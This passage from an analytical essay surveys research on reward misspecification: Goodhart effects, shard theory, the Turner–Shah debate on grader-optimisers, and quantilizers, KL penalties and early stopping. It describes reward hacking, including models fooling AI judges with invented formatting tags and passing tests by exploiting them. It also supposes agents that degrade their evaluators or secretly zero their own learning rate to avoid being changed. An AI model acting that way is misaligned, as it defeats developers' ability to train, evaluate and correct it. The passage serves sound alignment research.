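Here w is the weight the designers give the quality, r is the weight the grader gives it, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent's behaviour comes from the grader rather than from aims the agent shares with the designers.

Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts less effort than the designers would like into every unevaluated quality, at least if every quality gets some effort, and that the overall result is worse than the best possible. The proof is sound, but the loss may be tiny. Suppose a research assistant divides 100 units of effort between clear writing and checking sources, and the grader scores only the writing. Let each quality equal the square root of the effort spent on it, and let the true total be the sum of the two. The assistant gives source checking a weight of 1 − λ instead of 1. An even split gives the best total,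 14.14. With λ = 0.1 the assistant spends 55 units on writing, and the total is 14.12. With λ = 0.5 it spends 80, and the total is 13.42. It almost stops checking sources only when λ reaches 0.9, and the total then drops to 10.95.

This part of the model also does not imply that a more capable agent does worse. If λ stays the same, doubling the assistant's effort increases the total by 41%.

When an agent uses tools, each tool adds a quality to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If all pairs interact, an agent with 5 tools has at least 15 qualities to check, and one with 50 tools has at least 1,275. Graders that cover two qualities per tool would cover at most 67% of the qualities with 5 tools, but only 8% with 50. Wang and Huang prove that, as tools are added, the share covered approaches zero unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of the number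 of tools.

They conclude that the distortion must keep getting worse, but this assumes that distortion grows as coverage shrinks, which their first result does not establish. In the square-root example with λ = 0.5, evaluating one quality out of two loses 5% of the best total, while evaluating one out of a hundred loses only 0.5%. With a hundred qualities, the agent spends nearly all its effort on the 99 that are not evaluated, and divides it sensibly among them.

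Wang and Huang predict that agents will start to over-optimise above some capability threshold, B*, but they present this as a conjecture. They assume that more capable agents produce work that is harder to evaluate, and that an agent can also spend effort on making evaluation harder still. A weak agent gains more from doing the work than from degrading the evaluation. As its capability grows, the returns from extra work diminish, and above B* it starts to put effort into degrading the evaluation. Just above B*, greater capability could make the designers worse off. The model leaves out tampering with the physical reward signal, which a capable enough agent might also do. Wang and Huang sketch why the returns from work and from degrading the evaluation should cross, but have not proved in general that they cross only once.

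### From a bad optimum to a trained system

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes a robot that optimises completely, and Wang and Huang's agent finds its best division of effort exactly. Trained networks fall short of this for three reasons, according to Maier and colleagues: a network cannot represent every possible policy, it trains on a limited sample of situations, and the algorithm stops before it finds the best parameters. They treat these shortfalls as another way a system can depart from its developers' intentions. But the shortfalls also weaken any argument that starts from the optimum, because it may not matter how bad the proxy-maximising policy is if training never comes near it.

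The strength of this reply depends on where the harm begins. The hospital agent would maximise its reward with 100 hours of treatment, but treatment beyond 50 hours does harm. If the agent stops at 65, the hospital is still better off than at the start. If it stops at 90, the hospital is much worse off, even though the agent never reached its maximum reward.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often such a fall occurs in small simulated environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. They made proxies by mixing the true reward with an unrelated one, then increased the optimisation pressure step by step. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The algorithm can come close to the optimum in environments this simple, so stopping too early is unlikely to be the reason the other experiments showed no fall.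 In most experiments, optimising an imperfect reward almost fully did not cause this kind of harm. The percentage depends on the researchers' choice of environments and proxies, and is weak evidence of how often language models would show the same fall.

Karwowski and colleagues explain this geometrically. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and training moves through it in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. When training reaches a face, it has to turn and move along that face, and the new direction may lead away from the true reward. This is less likely when the angle between the two rewards is smaller, so a better proxy reduces the risk even if it is still imperfect. They also derive a rule for stopping early that avoids the fall in true reward, though it gives up some reward.

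The gap between training and the optimum can also shrink suddenly. Skalse and colleagues mention Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot that learned to cartwheel when optimisation improved. It scored so far above earlier agents that it broke the simulator.

Maier and colleagues go further and call harmful over-optimisation a plausible default for general-purpose AI, which is why they want a limit on optimisation. They reason that thin tails are unlikely because errors can grow along any of the many dimensions that the reward leaves unconstrained. This is an informed guess, since the theorems they cite cover particular families of distributions. They also argue that nobody can know the tails of the error, because nobody can write down the true goal. That would also prevent anyone from showing that the tails are heavy, so their argument is stronger as a reason for caution than as a prediction.

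### What a better reward could change

No reward can abolish limits on time, money or attention, but a better one can leave less out. Suppose the hospital's reward includes both activities but gives cleaning only half the weight it deserves:

reward = ln x + ½ ln y

An agent that perfectly maximises this reward chooses about 67 hours of treatment and 33 of cleaning. The true value is then 7.71, below the best possible 7.82 but above the 7.65 at the start. In this case, maximising a reward with badly wrong weights is safe, but maximising one that omits cleaning is disastrous. Developers who want to avoid the failure described by the incomplete-proxy theorem should therefore worry about omissions before exact weights.

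Covering everything is still hard. Maier and colleagues argue that human preferences are too vague and context-dependent to specify completely, and often inconsistent even within one person. A learned reward model does not need an explicit list, however, since it can respond to qualities that nobody has named. Wang and Huang disagree. They argue that a grader giving a single overall score provides only one dimension of feedback, and so covers less than one that scores several qualities separately. But coverage depends on whether the score responds to every important quality in roughly the right proportion, not on the number of scores. If the research assistant's grader gave one score equal to the sum of the two qualities, the assistant would divide its effort evenly, as the designers want.

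Developers can remove heavy-tailed errors more easily, by capping how high or low the reward can go. A test that returns only 0 or 1, for example, cannot hugely overrate an output. Capping works less well if the true value is itself heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to consider huge gains or losses if its rewards were capped. A cap also limits the size of each error without preventing errors, so a shipping function that has memorised the test orders would still earn the full 1.

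## The case that the reward need not be robust

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, like most results of its kind, assumes that an agent maximises its reward. Alex Turner questioned that assumption in several essays from 2022. He argued that a reward shapes what an agent wants without necessarily becoming what it wants, and that designers who keep those two roles separate don't need a robust reward. He developed the argument with Quintin Pope, a *shard theory* researcher. Shard theorists think that people and neural networks learn many separate desires, each active in particular situations, rather than one goal that they pursue everywhere.

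### Reward as a chisel

In the simplest policy-gradient method, the algorithm updates the network's parameters θ after each action:

change in θ = learning rate × reward × ∇ log π(action)

Here π(action) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took. The gradient ∇ log π(action) is the direction that raises this probability fastest, and the reward sets the size of the step.

Suppose a robot can turn left towards a diamond or right towards a wall, and its only parameters are a preference for each direction. The difference between the preferences determines the chance of turning left, by the same formula that turns a difference in rewards into the probability of an annotator's choice. Both preferences start at 0, so the chance is 50%. The robot turns left and earns a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 1, the preferences become 0.5 and −0.5, and the chance of turning left next time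 rises to 73%. A reward of 2 would have raised it to 88%.

The reward enters this calculation only as a multiplier. The robot need not observe the reward, remember it or know that it exists. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner compares the reward to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws. The treats are a good way to teach the trick, even though lifted paws aren't the trainer's goal.

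What a robot comes to want depends on which of its computations led to the rewarded action. If a person presses a reward button whenever the robot puts litter in a bin, the robot is probably processing information about litter when it is rewarded, so the update strengthens computations such as "if that is litter, pick it up". The robot may later find out about the button, but if it cares about litter, it has a reason not to press it, because doing so would train it to press buttons and neglect litter.

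The equation shows that reward is not a policy's goal by definition, but reward could still become the goal if the policy already reasons about reward while it acts and training strengthens that reasoning. Turner acknowledged this possibility in 2022, and in 2025 he accepted that it was more likely than he had thought for language models, which learn about rewards before reinforcement learning begins. His argument also mainly concerned policy-gradient methods. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted to an alignment forum, cites the pseudonymous writer Gwern as arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

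In the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the reward both teaches the agent and defines what it should maximise. De Font Reaulx, in slides from 2026, proposes another way to separate these two roles, by making the target a hidden quantity and treating reward signals as observations of it. Other evidence can then change what an agent wants. For example, someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, even before taking a bite. On this account, a misleading reward is bad evidence, which an agent could in principle discount. In Turner's account of reward as a chisel, by contrast, reward changes the agent whether or not the agent has reason to trust it.

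Turner would also concentrate on the early and middle stages of training, when supervision is easier. A superintelligent AI system could secretly set its own learning rate to zero to avoid being changed, or set its own reward to change itself. By then the designers' reward would make no difference, so they would never have to score the system's plan for, say, a high-tech factory. This makes the grader's job smaller, but a mistake from the earlier stages could become permanent.

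### Wanting diamonds and wanting good marks

Suppose designers want an AI system that makes diamonds. A *values-executor* aims to make diamonds. A *grader-optimiser* aims for high marks from a grader that estimates how many diamonds each plan will produce. If the grader gives an absurdly high mark to a worthless plan, the grader-optimiser has a strong reason to find that plan, while the values-executor has none because the plan yields no diamonds.

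Turner illustrates the difference with a mother whose son has been getting into trouble at school. If she could choose what he cares about, she could make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. At first he would act much the same either way.

As the boy who cares about her evaluations gets cleverer, he notices that she has a crush on his gym teacher, and that plans which keep him near the teacher score slightly higher in his model of her judgement. Later he works out her whole procedure for evaluating plans. He discovers that writing certain strange symbols on a blackboard, with his head tilted at exactly the right angle, makes his model of her return a score of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9, far more than any plan to do schoolwork could score.

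The boy who cares about hard work also evaluates plans, but he does so to get more work done. When his friends start talking about a video game before class, he predicts that he will daydream about it during maths, so he makes an excuse and walks away. He would rate this plan highly if asked, but that is not why he chose it. Turner thinks people usually plan like this. Someone who thinks of three ways to spend an evening and picks the one that sounds most fun is using an evaluation to have fun, and would gain nothing from a plan that only sounded fun.

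How widely an agent searches also matters. With ten options at each of twenty steps, an agent has 10²⁰ possible plans. If one plan in a trillion badly fools the grader, an agent that searches all of them will encounter 100 million such plans and pick whichever scores highest. An agent that considered three plans at random would have about three chances in a trillion of encountering at least one. But Rohin Shah pointed out that a capable agent doesn't draw its plans at random, so considering only three is no protection without an explanation of how the agent arrived at those three.

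Turner is 95% confident that any such grader will have inputs that earn high marks for reasons unrelated to what it is meant to measure. His reasons are that the space of plans is enormous, the agent searching it may be superintelligent, and real tasks have no precise definition of success. Even if the grader could not be fooled, Turner would object to a design in which one part works to trick another that works to avoid being tricked. He borrows a comparison with a toaster that contains a tiny refrigerator to cool the toast.

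The argument shows that a grader-optimiser has a motive to exploit its grader, at least if it can tell that it may be able to get high marks without producing diamonds. Whether it succeeds depends on how its abilities compare with the grader's, and Shah maintained that a grader could still be robust enough.

### Why values might tolerate errors

Turner's claim that values need not be robust depends on his definition of a value as an influence on decisions that certain situations activate. A liking for sweets might consist of thousands of small habits, such as picking up a sweet on seeing one, adding a stop at the shop when hungry, and salivating at the word "sweets". Someone who stopped salivating at the word would still like sweets. A grader-optimiser, by contrast, searches for the option with the highest mark, so a single mistaken mark may ruin its choice.

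Turner describes values as steering optimisation, rather than being what the agent optimises against. An agent that can reflect on its own thinking also uses its values to decide what to think about. Suppose an agent that values diamonds considers searching through every possible plan and carrying out the one that looks best for diamonds. It can predict that this search would probably turn up a plan that it overrates, leaving it with fewer diamonds, so it rejects that way of searching. The agent tries to avoid such errors, though it may still make them by accident.

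Christiano's second step aims for a system that does no optimisation beyond pursuing the intended objective. Turner thinks this is unnecessary, because an agent that strongly values both people and paperclips could protect people and make paperclips. An agent can often use the same resources to pursue several values, as someone who likes apples and bananas can buy both on one trip. But he thinks a value may be too weak to last, as when a person who fears spiders decides the fear is silly and gets rid of it through therapy. An AI system must not come to treat its concern for people in the same way.

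That exception could be important. One respondent objected that Turner's account fits people who act mostly on habit, and that more reflective agents study their own habits, infer what these are for, and adopt that purpose as an explicit goal. A kind person might start with many ordinary scruples, condense them into utilitarianism and then discard the scruples that don't fit. If an AI system did something similar, small differences between its initial values could become large ones. Turner himself expects that some changes in the strength of an agent's values would abruptly change its behaviour, and calls this a key source of danger. The example of the sweets therefore shows that some errors are harmless, but doesn't show which ones.

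### The argument from human values

Turner and Pope also point to humans, the only minds known to have human values. The brain contains circuits that respond to things such as sugar and shape what a person learns. Yet people don't simply try to activate these circuits. Turner gives the example of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade. Past rewards helped to form the soldier's loyalty to his friends, but he can't expect the act to bring him more reward.

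The brain's reward isn't robust either. Turner cites a 1986 medical case in which doctors implanted an electrode in the thalamus of a woman with chronic pain and gave her a device to control it. She found the stimulation erotic and spent whole days stimulating herself. She lost interest in her husband and children, neglected her hygiene and developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. People can therefore acquire ordinary human values from a reward that leads to very harmful behaviour when somebody optimises it directly.

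In the language of inner and outer alignment, human values are an inner alignment failure, because people learned to want things other than the reward that trained them. Pope concludes that researchers should study which values such failures produce in different circumstances, and try to bring about one that produces values compatible with ours. Researchers who try to prevent all such failures have ruled out the only process known to have produced human values. David Udell, who discussed the essay with Turner, adds a comparison with bringing up children. Parents don't design a childhood that even a genius couldn't exploit. They can reward behaviour in a small child that they would not want an adult to take to extremes, partly because children can learn to steer their own development.

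Turner presents the argument from humans as a clue rather than a proof. The human case shows that an exploitable reward can train an agent that doesn't devote itself to exploiting it, but it is much weaker evidence about how often this would happen in an artificial network. Any process that formed humans would count as having produced human values, so we can infer little from its success about what a different process would produce. Children also inherit reward circuits that evolution shaped over a very long time, which is why Byrnes wants to study those circuits before designing rewards for AI. Most people have never had an electrode like that woman's, whereas a capable AI system might be able to access its own reward directly.

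Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, argued that humans are a less reassuring example than Turner suggests. People join cults and adopt destructive ideologies even though they consider few plans and don't want to fool themselves. An AI system as capable as a whole society might have to search as widely as a society does, and would then come across dangerous ideas at least as often. Turner replied that in most of these cases someone else was trying to persuade people, but he also said that Dai's examples had raised his estimate of how common dangerous thoughts are.

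### Training an agent to value diamonds

If the reward is only a tool for shaping an AI system's values, designers need to know which rewards produce which values. Turner calls this the main unsolved problem of alignment. His *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) sketches how simple techniques might produce an AI system that makes lots of diamonds. Making diamonds is a simpler goal than satisfying human values, but it still tests whether designers can instil a goal they choose. The scenario would count as a success even if the system killed everyone, as long as it went on to make diamonds.

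In the story, designers pretrain a network until it can recognise diamonds, have it imitate people walking towards them in a simulation, and then reward it for approaching them. Turner imagines the designers watching and deciding whether to give a reward on between 50 and 1,000 occasions. Some of these decisions can be wrong. If someone accidentally rewards the robot while it is beside a wall, this might slightly strengthen a useless habit of turning round near walls, but the robot would still like diamonds.

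According to *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Nate Soares of MIRI thought such training would instead produce goals about glittering things, stones cut in certain styles, or being near diamonds. Turner asked why the robot would learn only these goals and not a liking for diamonds as well. He agreed that the liking might fail to form properly, and named this as a primary way the story could go wrong, but he expected relatively simple changes to the training to solve the problem.

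Soares also objected that a robot trained only to approach diamonds would never learn to think. It would need harder tasks to become intelligent, and the rewards for those tasks would encourage goals that have nothing to do with diamonds. This is a problem for Turner's point about timing, because the robot's values would have to survive the training that makes it capable.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, raised the problem of mistakes that follow a pattern. Suppose the designers give 1,000 rewards, of which 950 are for diamonds and 50 for convincing glass imitations. A network that valued diamonds would have earned 950 of these rewards, while one that valued *whatever the designers take for a diamond* would have earned all 1,000, so training would favour the wrong value. Turner replied that a comparison with perfect labels is irrelevant, and that critics need to explain how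 the errors would change what forms inside the network. Counting rewards doesn't settle the matter, since a network that already has a strong concept of diamonds may keep using it. But a network can learn from a consistent mistake in a way that it can't from an occasional slip.

### Shah's reply

Shah agreed that an agent which searches for the highest-rated plan will tend to find errors in the ratings. He disagreed that designers should therefore give up on such agents, because he saw no reason to think the alternative avoided the underlying problem. Any useful AI system has to choose plans that are far better than average, and people's knowledge of what is good has to influence that choice. That knowledge reaches a grader-optimiser through the grader and a values-executor through the training that instilled its values, and that training can go wrong as well.

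So the mother might end up with a boy who isn't the child she wanted, one who values challenging work and keeps enrolling in harder courses while his marks get worse. In the diamond case, the designers might mistake a picture of a diamond for a real one and reward the plan that produced it, which would teach the agent to favour plans that produce pictures of diamonds. Or they might reward the agent for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, which did lead to diamonds in training, and later find that its goal is to fill the universe with clear quartz.

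These errors change what the agent wants. An agent that has learned to value pictures wants the wrong thing, whereas a person who loses one of the habits that make up a liking for sweets still wants sweets. Turner's claim that values direct the search doesn't help in this case, because the agent would use all its intelligence to search for ways to satisfy the wrong value.

Shah also thought that Turner had compared the two designs unequally, by including the designers for grader-optimisers but not for values-executors. When both comparisons include the designers, both designs have a Goodhart problem. The designers of a grader-optimiser try to make high marks track what they want, and the agent looks for high marks. The designers of a values-executor likewise try to make its values track what they want, and the agent looks for outcomes that those values favour. If the values track what the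 designers want poorly, the outcome they favour most may be terrible for the designers.

Turner objected that a values-executor has no interest in the mismatch itself. If his child likes mocha and he likes latte, the child isn't searching for ways in which their tastes differ. Charles Foster made a similar point, and Shah replied that a grader-optimiser has no interest in the gap between marks and diamonds either. It wants high marks, and will make diamonds if that is the best way to get them. Shah's reply seems right, because designers have to worry about what an agent does in pursuit of its aim, whether or not it has any interest in departing from theirs.

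### Counter-replies and three tests

Turner's main counter-reply was that values don't have to be perfect. Shah had said he would be about as happy with an AI system that shared his current values as with one that had the values he would reach after ideal reflection. Turner took this as evidence that moderate differences in values are tolerable, whereas overrating a single plan can ruin a grader-optimiser. But Shah's reason was that a careful agent with his current values would itself try to work out what he would want on reflection. That reason doesn't apply to an agent that had learned to value pictures of diamonds, because reflection would only lead it to better pictures.

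Foster argued that a values-executor leaves designers with fewer problems to solve than a grader-optimiser. To get diamonds from a grader-optimiser, designers must make it care about the grader's marks and also build a grader that it cannot exploit. With a values-executor, they only have to make it care about diamonds. Both designs need the agent to have the right concept, but Foster doubted that "diamond" is much harder to teach than "what the grader would say". A values-executor could still mistake cubic zirconia for diamond, but it would then have a reason to improve its own tests, so the designers would not have to make them foolproof in advance.

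Shah agreed that there were two problems but rejected the conclusion. He thought both came from the difficulty of accurately evaluating what an AI system does. If the designers can't tell diamonds from pictures, they will reward the wrong thoughts and instil the wrong value. If they can evaluate the system's plans accurately, they already have a robust grader. Solving the problem of instilling values would therefore also solve the evaluator problem. Shah admitted that the argument was loose. For example, an 80% solution might be enough to instil values, while a grader-optimiser might need one that was better than 99%.

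Earlier in the exchange, Shah had listed three kinds of argument that could persuade him to favour values-executors:

- a problem that grader-optimisers have and values-executors don't
- a problem that is much worse for grader-optimisers than its counterpart is for values-executors
- a solution that works better for values-executors

He wanted these to involve actual bad outcomes, and not just statements about what an agent cares about.

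Foster argued that grader-optimisers have a unique problem, because they still want to manipulate the grader even when training gives them exactly the aim that the designers chose. Shah replied that the designers' plan also included a grader that the agent couldn't manipulate, so no harm would result if the whole plan succeeded. Both are right under their own definitions of success. Foster has shown that designers of a grader-optimiser need to succeed at one more thing, but this matters little if succeeding at instilling values would already have given them a good enough grader.

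Turner's argument is stronger as a claim about a difference of degree. A values-executor needs accurate rewards only while it is learning its values, but a grader-optimiser needs accurate marks for every plan it considers, including those it thinks of after becoming much more capable. Shah responded that values-executors are not safe to leave alone either, because many people, given the power to edit their own brains, might carelessly destroy themselves. A good grader would reject any plan that made the agent smarter without improving the grader to match. These are sensible warnings about both designs, but a grader-optimiser still needs accurate marks after a values-executor has stopped needing accurate rewards. If 80% really is enough for one design and 99% is not enough for the other, Turner is right to prefer values-executors. Neither side had measured those numbers, so experiments that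 compare the approaches would have to estimate them.

Interpretability was the best candidate for a solution that favours values-executors. Foster argued that if designers could read an agent's reasons, they could reinforce only the right ones, even when its plans were too complicated to judge. With a grader-optimiser, they would need to keep using the same tool for as long as the agent ran, because it would always have a motive to get past it. Shah agreed that designers might well come to evaluate an agent's plans accurately by reading its reasons.

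But he also saw an advantage in grader-optimisers, because their designers don't have to settle on a goal in advance. A grader uncertain whether diamonds or sapphires were better could give the highest mark to a plan for finding out. This could matter for tasks such as helping people decide what they want. By the end, Foster still found values-executors more promising but agreed that this was not obvious, while Shah said he would choose grader-optimisers if he had to.

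### Motivation and training

Foster observed that Turner's criticism of grader-optimisers is about how an agent should be motivated, not how it should be trained. Turner agrees that designers may use a grader in training. The designers in his own diamond story do so whenever they watch the robot and decide whether to reward it. Foster gave the example of a simulated agent that learned to do a backflip from human feedback. As he interprets it, the agent learned from people's judgements but does not do the backflip by working out what those judgements would be.

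Someone can therefore oppose grader-optimisers and still support better graders. Shah would work on amplification, debate and interpretability even if he were certain that designers should build values-executors, because each could reveal when an agent was learning a slightly wrong value. He also expected most AI systems in the near to medium term to aim directly at outcomes, even if developers trained them with these methods. Turner thought it would be remarkable if such a large change in the theory of motivation left research priorities the same. He feared that researchers would waste years trying to build graders that nothing could exploit, instead of learning how particular rewards change a network.

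Turner's argument removes the need for a strictly robust reward, provided that the agent never takes high marks as its main aim, but it doesn't follow that designers can use a careless one. In reply to a critic, Turner considered the possibility that designers would have to reward the agent very carefully in every situation it actually encountered, until it was smart enough to steer its own training. He pointed out that this is still far easier than grading every plan the agent could imagine. The reward would still need to be robust in a sense, but only enough for what happens in training.

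How much easier it is depends on the training. A team could check each of the 1,000 rewards in Turner's story by hand, but not the rewards for ten million responses from a coding model. Some of those responses may pass the tests by exploiting them, and training would strengthen whatever computations produced those responses, even if the model had never reasoned about its reward.

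## The case for limiting the optimisation instead

Another view is that an imperfect reward is safe enough if the agent doesn't optimise it too far. The hospital agent whose reward omitted cleaning, for example, would have left the hospital better off if something had stopped it in time. Maier and colleagues want this kind of limit. It is hard to know where to set the limit when nobody can measure the true reward, so each method below relies on some other knowledge about the reward's errors.

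### Quantilizers

A maximiser takes the action with the highest expected reward, however strange that action is. In a paper summarised in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Jessica Taylor proposed an alternative, the *quantilizer*. It starts from a base distribution, such as the actions people might take in its place, weighted by how likely each action is. It ranks these actions by expected reward, keeps the top fraction q, and draws one at random. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks towards 0 it comes closer to maximising.

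Keeping only the top fraction q makes each surviving action 1/q times as likely as it was, and the other actions impossible. If γ(a) is the base's probability of taking action a, then

quantilizer's probability of a ≤ γ(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

quantilizer's expected harm ≤ (1/q) × base's expected harm

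Suppose an AI system has to find a plan for reducing cancer deaths, and a carelessly designed reward is highest for spreading another fatal disease that kills people first. A maximiser would choose that plan. If human researchers would choose it one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 1% would choose it at most one time in ten thousand.

No strategy with the same guarantee as a quantilizer earns a higher expected reward. The guarantee has to hold for every pattern of harm, including one where a single action causes all of it, so the strategy can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely. A quantilizer maximises expected reward within that limit by making the highest-scoring actions 1/q times as likely and dropping the rest.

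The designers need to know that actions drawn from the base are rarely harmful, but not which ones are harmful or why the reward overrates them. If people would choose the terrible plan one time in a hundred, a 1% quantilizer might choose it every time. Taylor also found that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. Suppose half of people's actions gain 1,000 and half lose 1,000, through side effects that the reward ignores. People break even on average, but the quantilizer may happen to favour the half that lose.

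The direction of the reward's errors matters too. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers a reward that may overrate actions but never underrates them. If it overrates people's actions by k on average, the true value of the quantilizer's choice is on average at least

average proxy reward of the top fraction q − k/q

Suppose people's actions have an average proxy reward of 5, and the top 10% of them average 9. If k is 0.1, a 10% quantilizer is guaranteed an average true reward of at least 8. If k is 1, the guarantee falls to −1, and imitating people is safer because it guarantees at least 4. If the proxy can also underestimate the true reward by any amount, the quantilizer has no guarantee, because huge errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the average over people's actions.

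Carey tested the idea on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers that imitated the highest-scoring human demonstrations beat the reinforcement learner on true reward in all three tasks. A 1% quantilizer was also substantially better than plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The guarantee assumes that a quantilizer can sample exactly from the top fraction, but the quantilizers there had to learn from a small selection of 380 recorded games.

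Repeated choices weaken the bound. An agent that runs a one in ten thousand risk of causing harm at every decision has about a 63% chance of causing it within ten thousand decisions. The bound weakens further when the harm requires several steps. Suppose a disaster takes three unusual steps, and people would take each one once in a thousand times and all three once in a billion. A 1% quantilizer might take each step once in ten times and all three once in a thousand, which is a million times as often as people would. Designers can restore the original bound by having the quantilizer choose among whole plans instead of single steps, but it then selects only once for the entire plan, so it gains less.

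The limit on a quantilizer's harm also limits its ability. If a person would find a certain proof once in a trillion attempts, a 1% quantilizer will produce it at most once in ten billion. A smaller q would raise that ceiling but loosen the bound on harm by the same factor. Sampling also takes a lot of compute when q is tiny. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, one proponent of a related idea said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

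### KL penalties

The usual limit in language-model training is a penalty on KL divergence from the starting policy. If π(y) is the trained policy's probability of response y, and π₀(y) is the starting policy's, training maximises

average reward − τ × average of ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

where both averages are over the trained policy's own responses. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers usually apply the reward model's score at the end of a response but spread the penalty over its tokens, the fragments of text that the model writes one at a time.

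The policy that maximises this objective multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(reward/τ), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. If one response's reward is 2 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of 7.4 when τ = 1 and 485 million when τ = 0.1.

A quantilizer caps how much more likely any single response can become, while a KL penalty depends only on the average logarithm of that increase. A 1% quantilizer makes no response more than 100 times as likely, and its KL divergence is at most 4.6 nats. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, a divergence of only 0.15 nats was enough to make one-in-a-billion responses ten million times as likely, which is why Kwa and colleagues could show that the penalty fails with such errors. Capping the reward gives the KL penalty a limit on each response too. If rewards lie between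 0 and 1, the best policy under the penalty makes no response more than e^(1/τ) times as likely, which is about 150 times for τ = 0.2 and 22,000 times for τ = 0.1.

Developers therefore need to know how common large errors are, and how far from the starting policy the grader stays accurate. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, link that distance to the amount of preference data. They model responses as having independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ. If a policy learns from M comparisons, a fraction p of all responses suits a given prompt, and the KL divergence is at most K, then

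gain in true reward ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

With p = 1% and 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 8.7, so the ceiling on the gain stops rising once K passes 8.7 nats, while the risk of over-optimisation keeps growing. Ten times as much data raises that threshold only to 11 nats. A scaling law of this form closely fitted experiments in which a 70-billion-parameter model stood in for the true reward and the reward models had up to 4 billion parameters.

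The penalty has a mixed record in practice. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model against an AI judge that did not reason before scoring. They tried four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1, and reward hacking, as measured by a stronger judge, was similar with all of them. Heavier penalties might have done better, but Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty acted much like stopping training early.

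Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that a penalty helped greatly when the judge was weak. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. Its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without the penalty, but rose to 55.5% with it. In similar runs with a smaller model, policies trained without the penalty learned to fool the judge by adding superfluous brackets and invented formatting tags.

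When a program checked the answers instead, the penalty hurt performance. The smaller model, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored 52.1% without it and 44.2% with it. Results like this give developers a reason to loosen the limit. *DAPO* (2025) drops the penalty for models that reason at length, arguing that they have to move far from their starting point anyway, and uses a verifiable reward to avoid the hacking seen with reward models. Ackermann and colleagues report that the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models have also left the penalty out. In *APO* (2025), however, a model that handles images and text learned to reason faster without the penalty but forgot earlier knowledge and did worse on general benchmarks.

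Developers can also loosen the limit by moving the policy it is measured from. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty for stability, but periodically replaces the starting policy in the formula with a recent copy of the trained one. Ackermann and colleagues calculate that if training reaches the optimum each time, i rounds of this are equivalent to a single round with the penalty divided by i. Ten rounds with τ = 1 therefore have the same effect as one round with τ = 0.1, and multiply the probability of a response, relative to one whose reward is lower by 2, by 485 million. Resetting improved true reward in most of their tests, which gives developers a reason to use it. A company will struggle to keep giving up eight points of accuracy to guard against a failure it has never seen if its rivals don't do the same.

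Ackermann and colleagues prefer a limit with smaller drawbacks. They penalise the size of the training gradient, which steers the policy away from sharp peaks in the reward. They reason that true quality should not change abruptly between similar responses, so a sharp peak is probably an error. With this penalty in place of the KL penalty, accuracy was 67.8% against the weak judge, and the smaller model reached 56.2% with the program. The method assumes that the reward's errors are sharp. If a grader mildly overrated a broad class of responses, there would be no sharp peak to avoid, and the penalty could even steer training towards that class.

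### Stopping early

A developer can also keep the objective unchanged and stop training before the true reward falls. Karwowski and colleagues worked out when to stop by treating the possible policies as points in a solid with flat faces. Each point's coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state. A reward is an arrow in the same space, and a step raises the reward if its angle to the arrow is less than 90°.

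The developer doesn't know the direction of the true reward's arrow, but suppose it lies within an angle θ of the proxy's. Training starts out along the proxy's arrow, then hits a face and has to turn. If the new direction makes an angle φ with the proxy's arrow, it makes an angle of at most φ + θ with the true one. As long as φ + θ is below 90°, the step raises the true reward, whichever candidate is the right one. Beyond that, it lowers at least one candidate. The rule is therefore to stop when

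proxy reward gained per unit of distance < sin θ × length of the proxy's arrow

For θ = 30°, training should stop once a step gains less than half the proxy reward that a step of the same length straight along the arrow would gain. For θ = 10°, it can continue until a step gains only 17% of that amount.

If the gain per unit of distance only falls during training, as it does when training always follows the steepest path, no later step will pass the test. The rule then picks whichever policy along the path has the best worst-case true reward. In the researchers' simulations, the rule prevented every fall in true reward.

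This protection reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the environment, with smaller losses when θ was small. The losses were large because the rule stops optimisation as soon as one candidate reward would fall, even if almost all the others would keep rising. Most of the experiments had shown no fall for the rule to prevent.

The method requires the developer to estimate θ. If the estimate is too high, training merely stops too soon, but if it is too low, the outcome can be as bad as with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ by having experts score a sample of behaviour, which works only where the experts can judge that behaviour. The rule also requires knowing how often the policy takes each action in each state, which can only be approximated in large environments.

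### Penalties on a different distance

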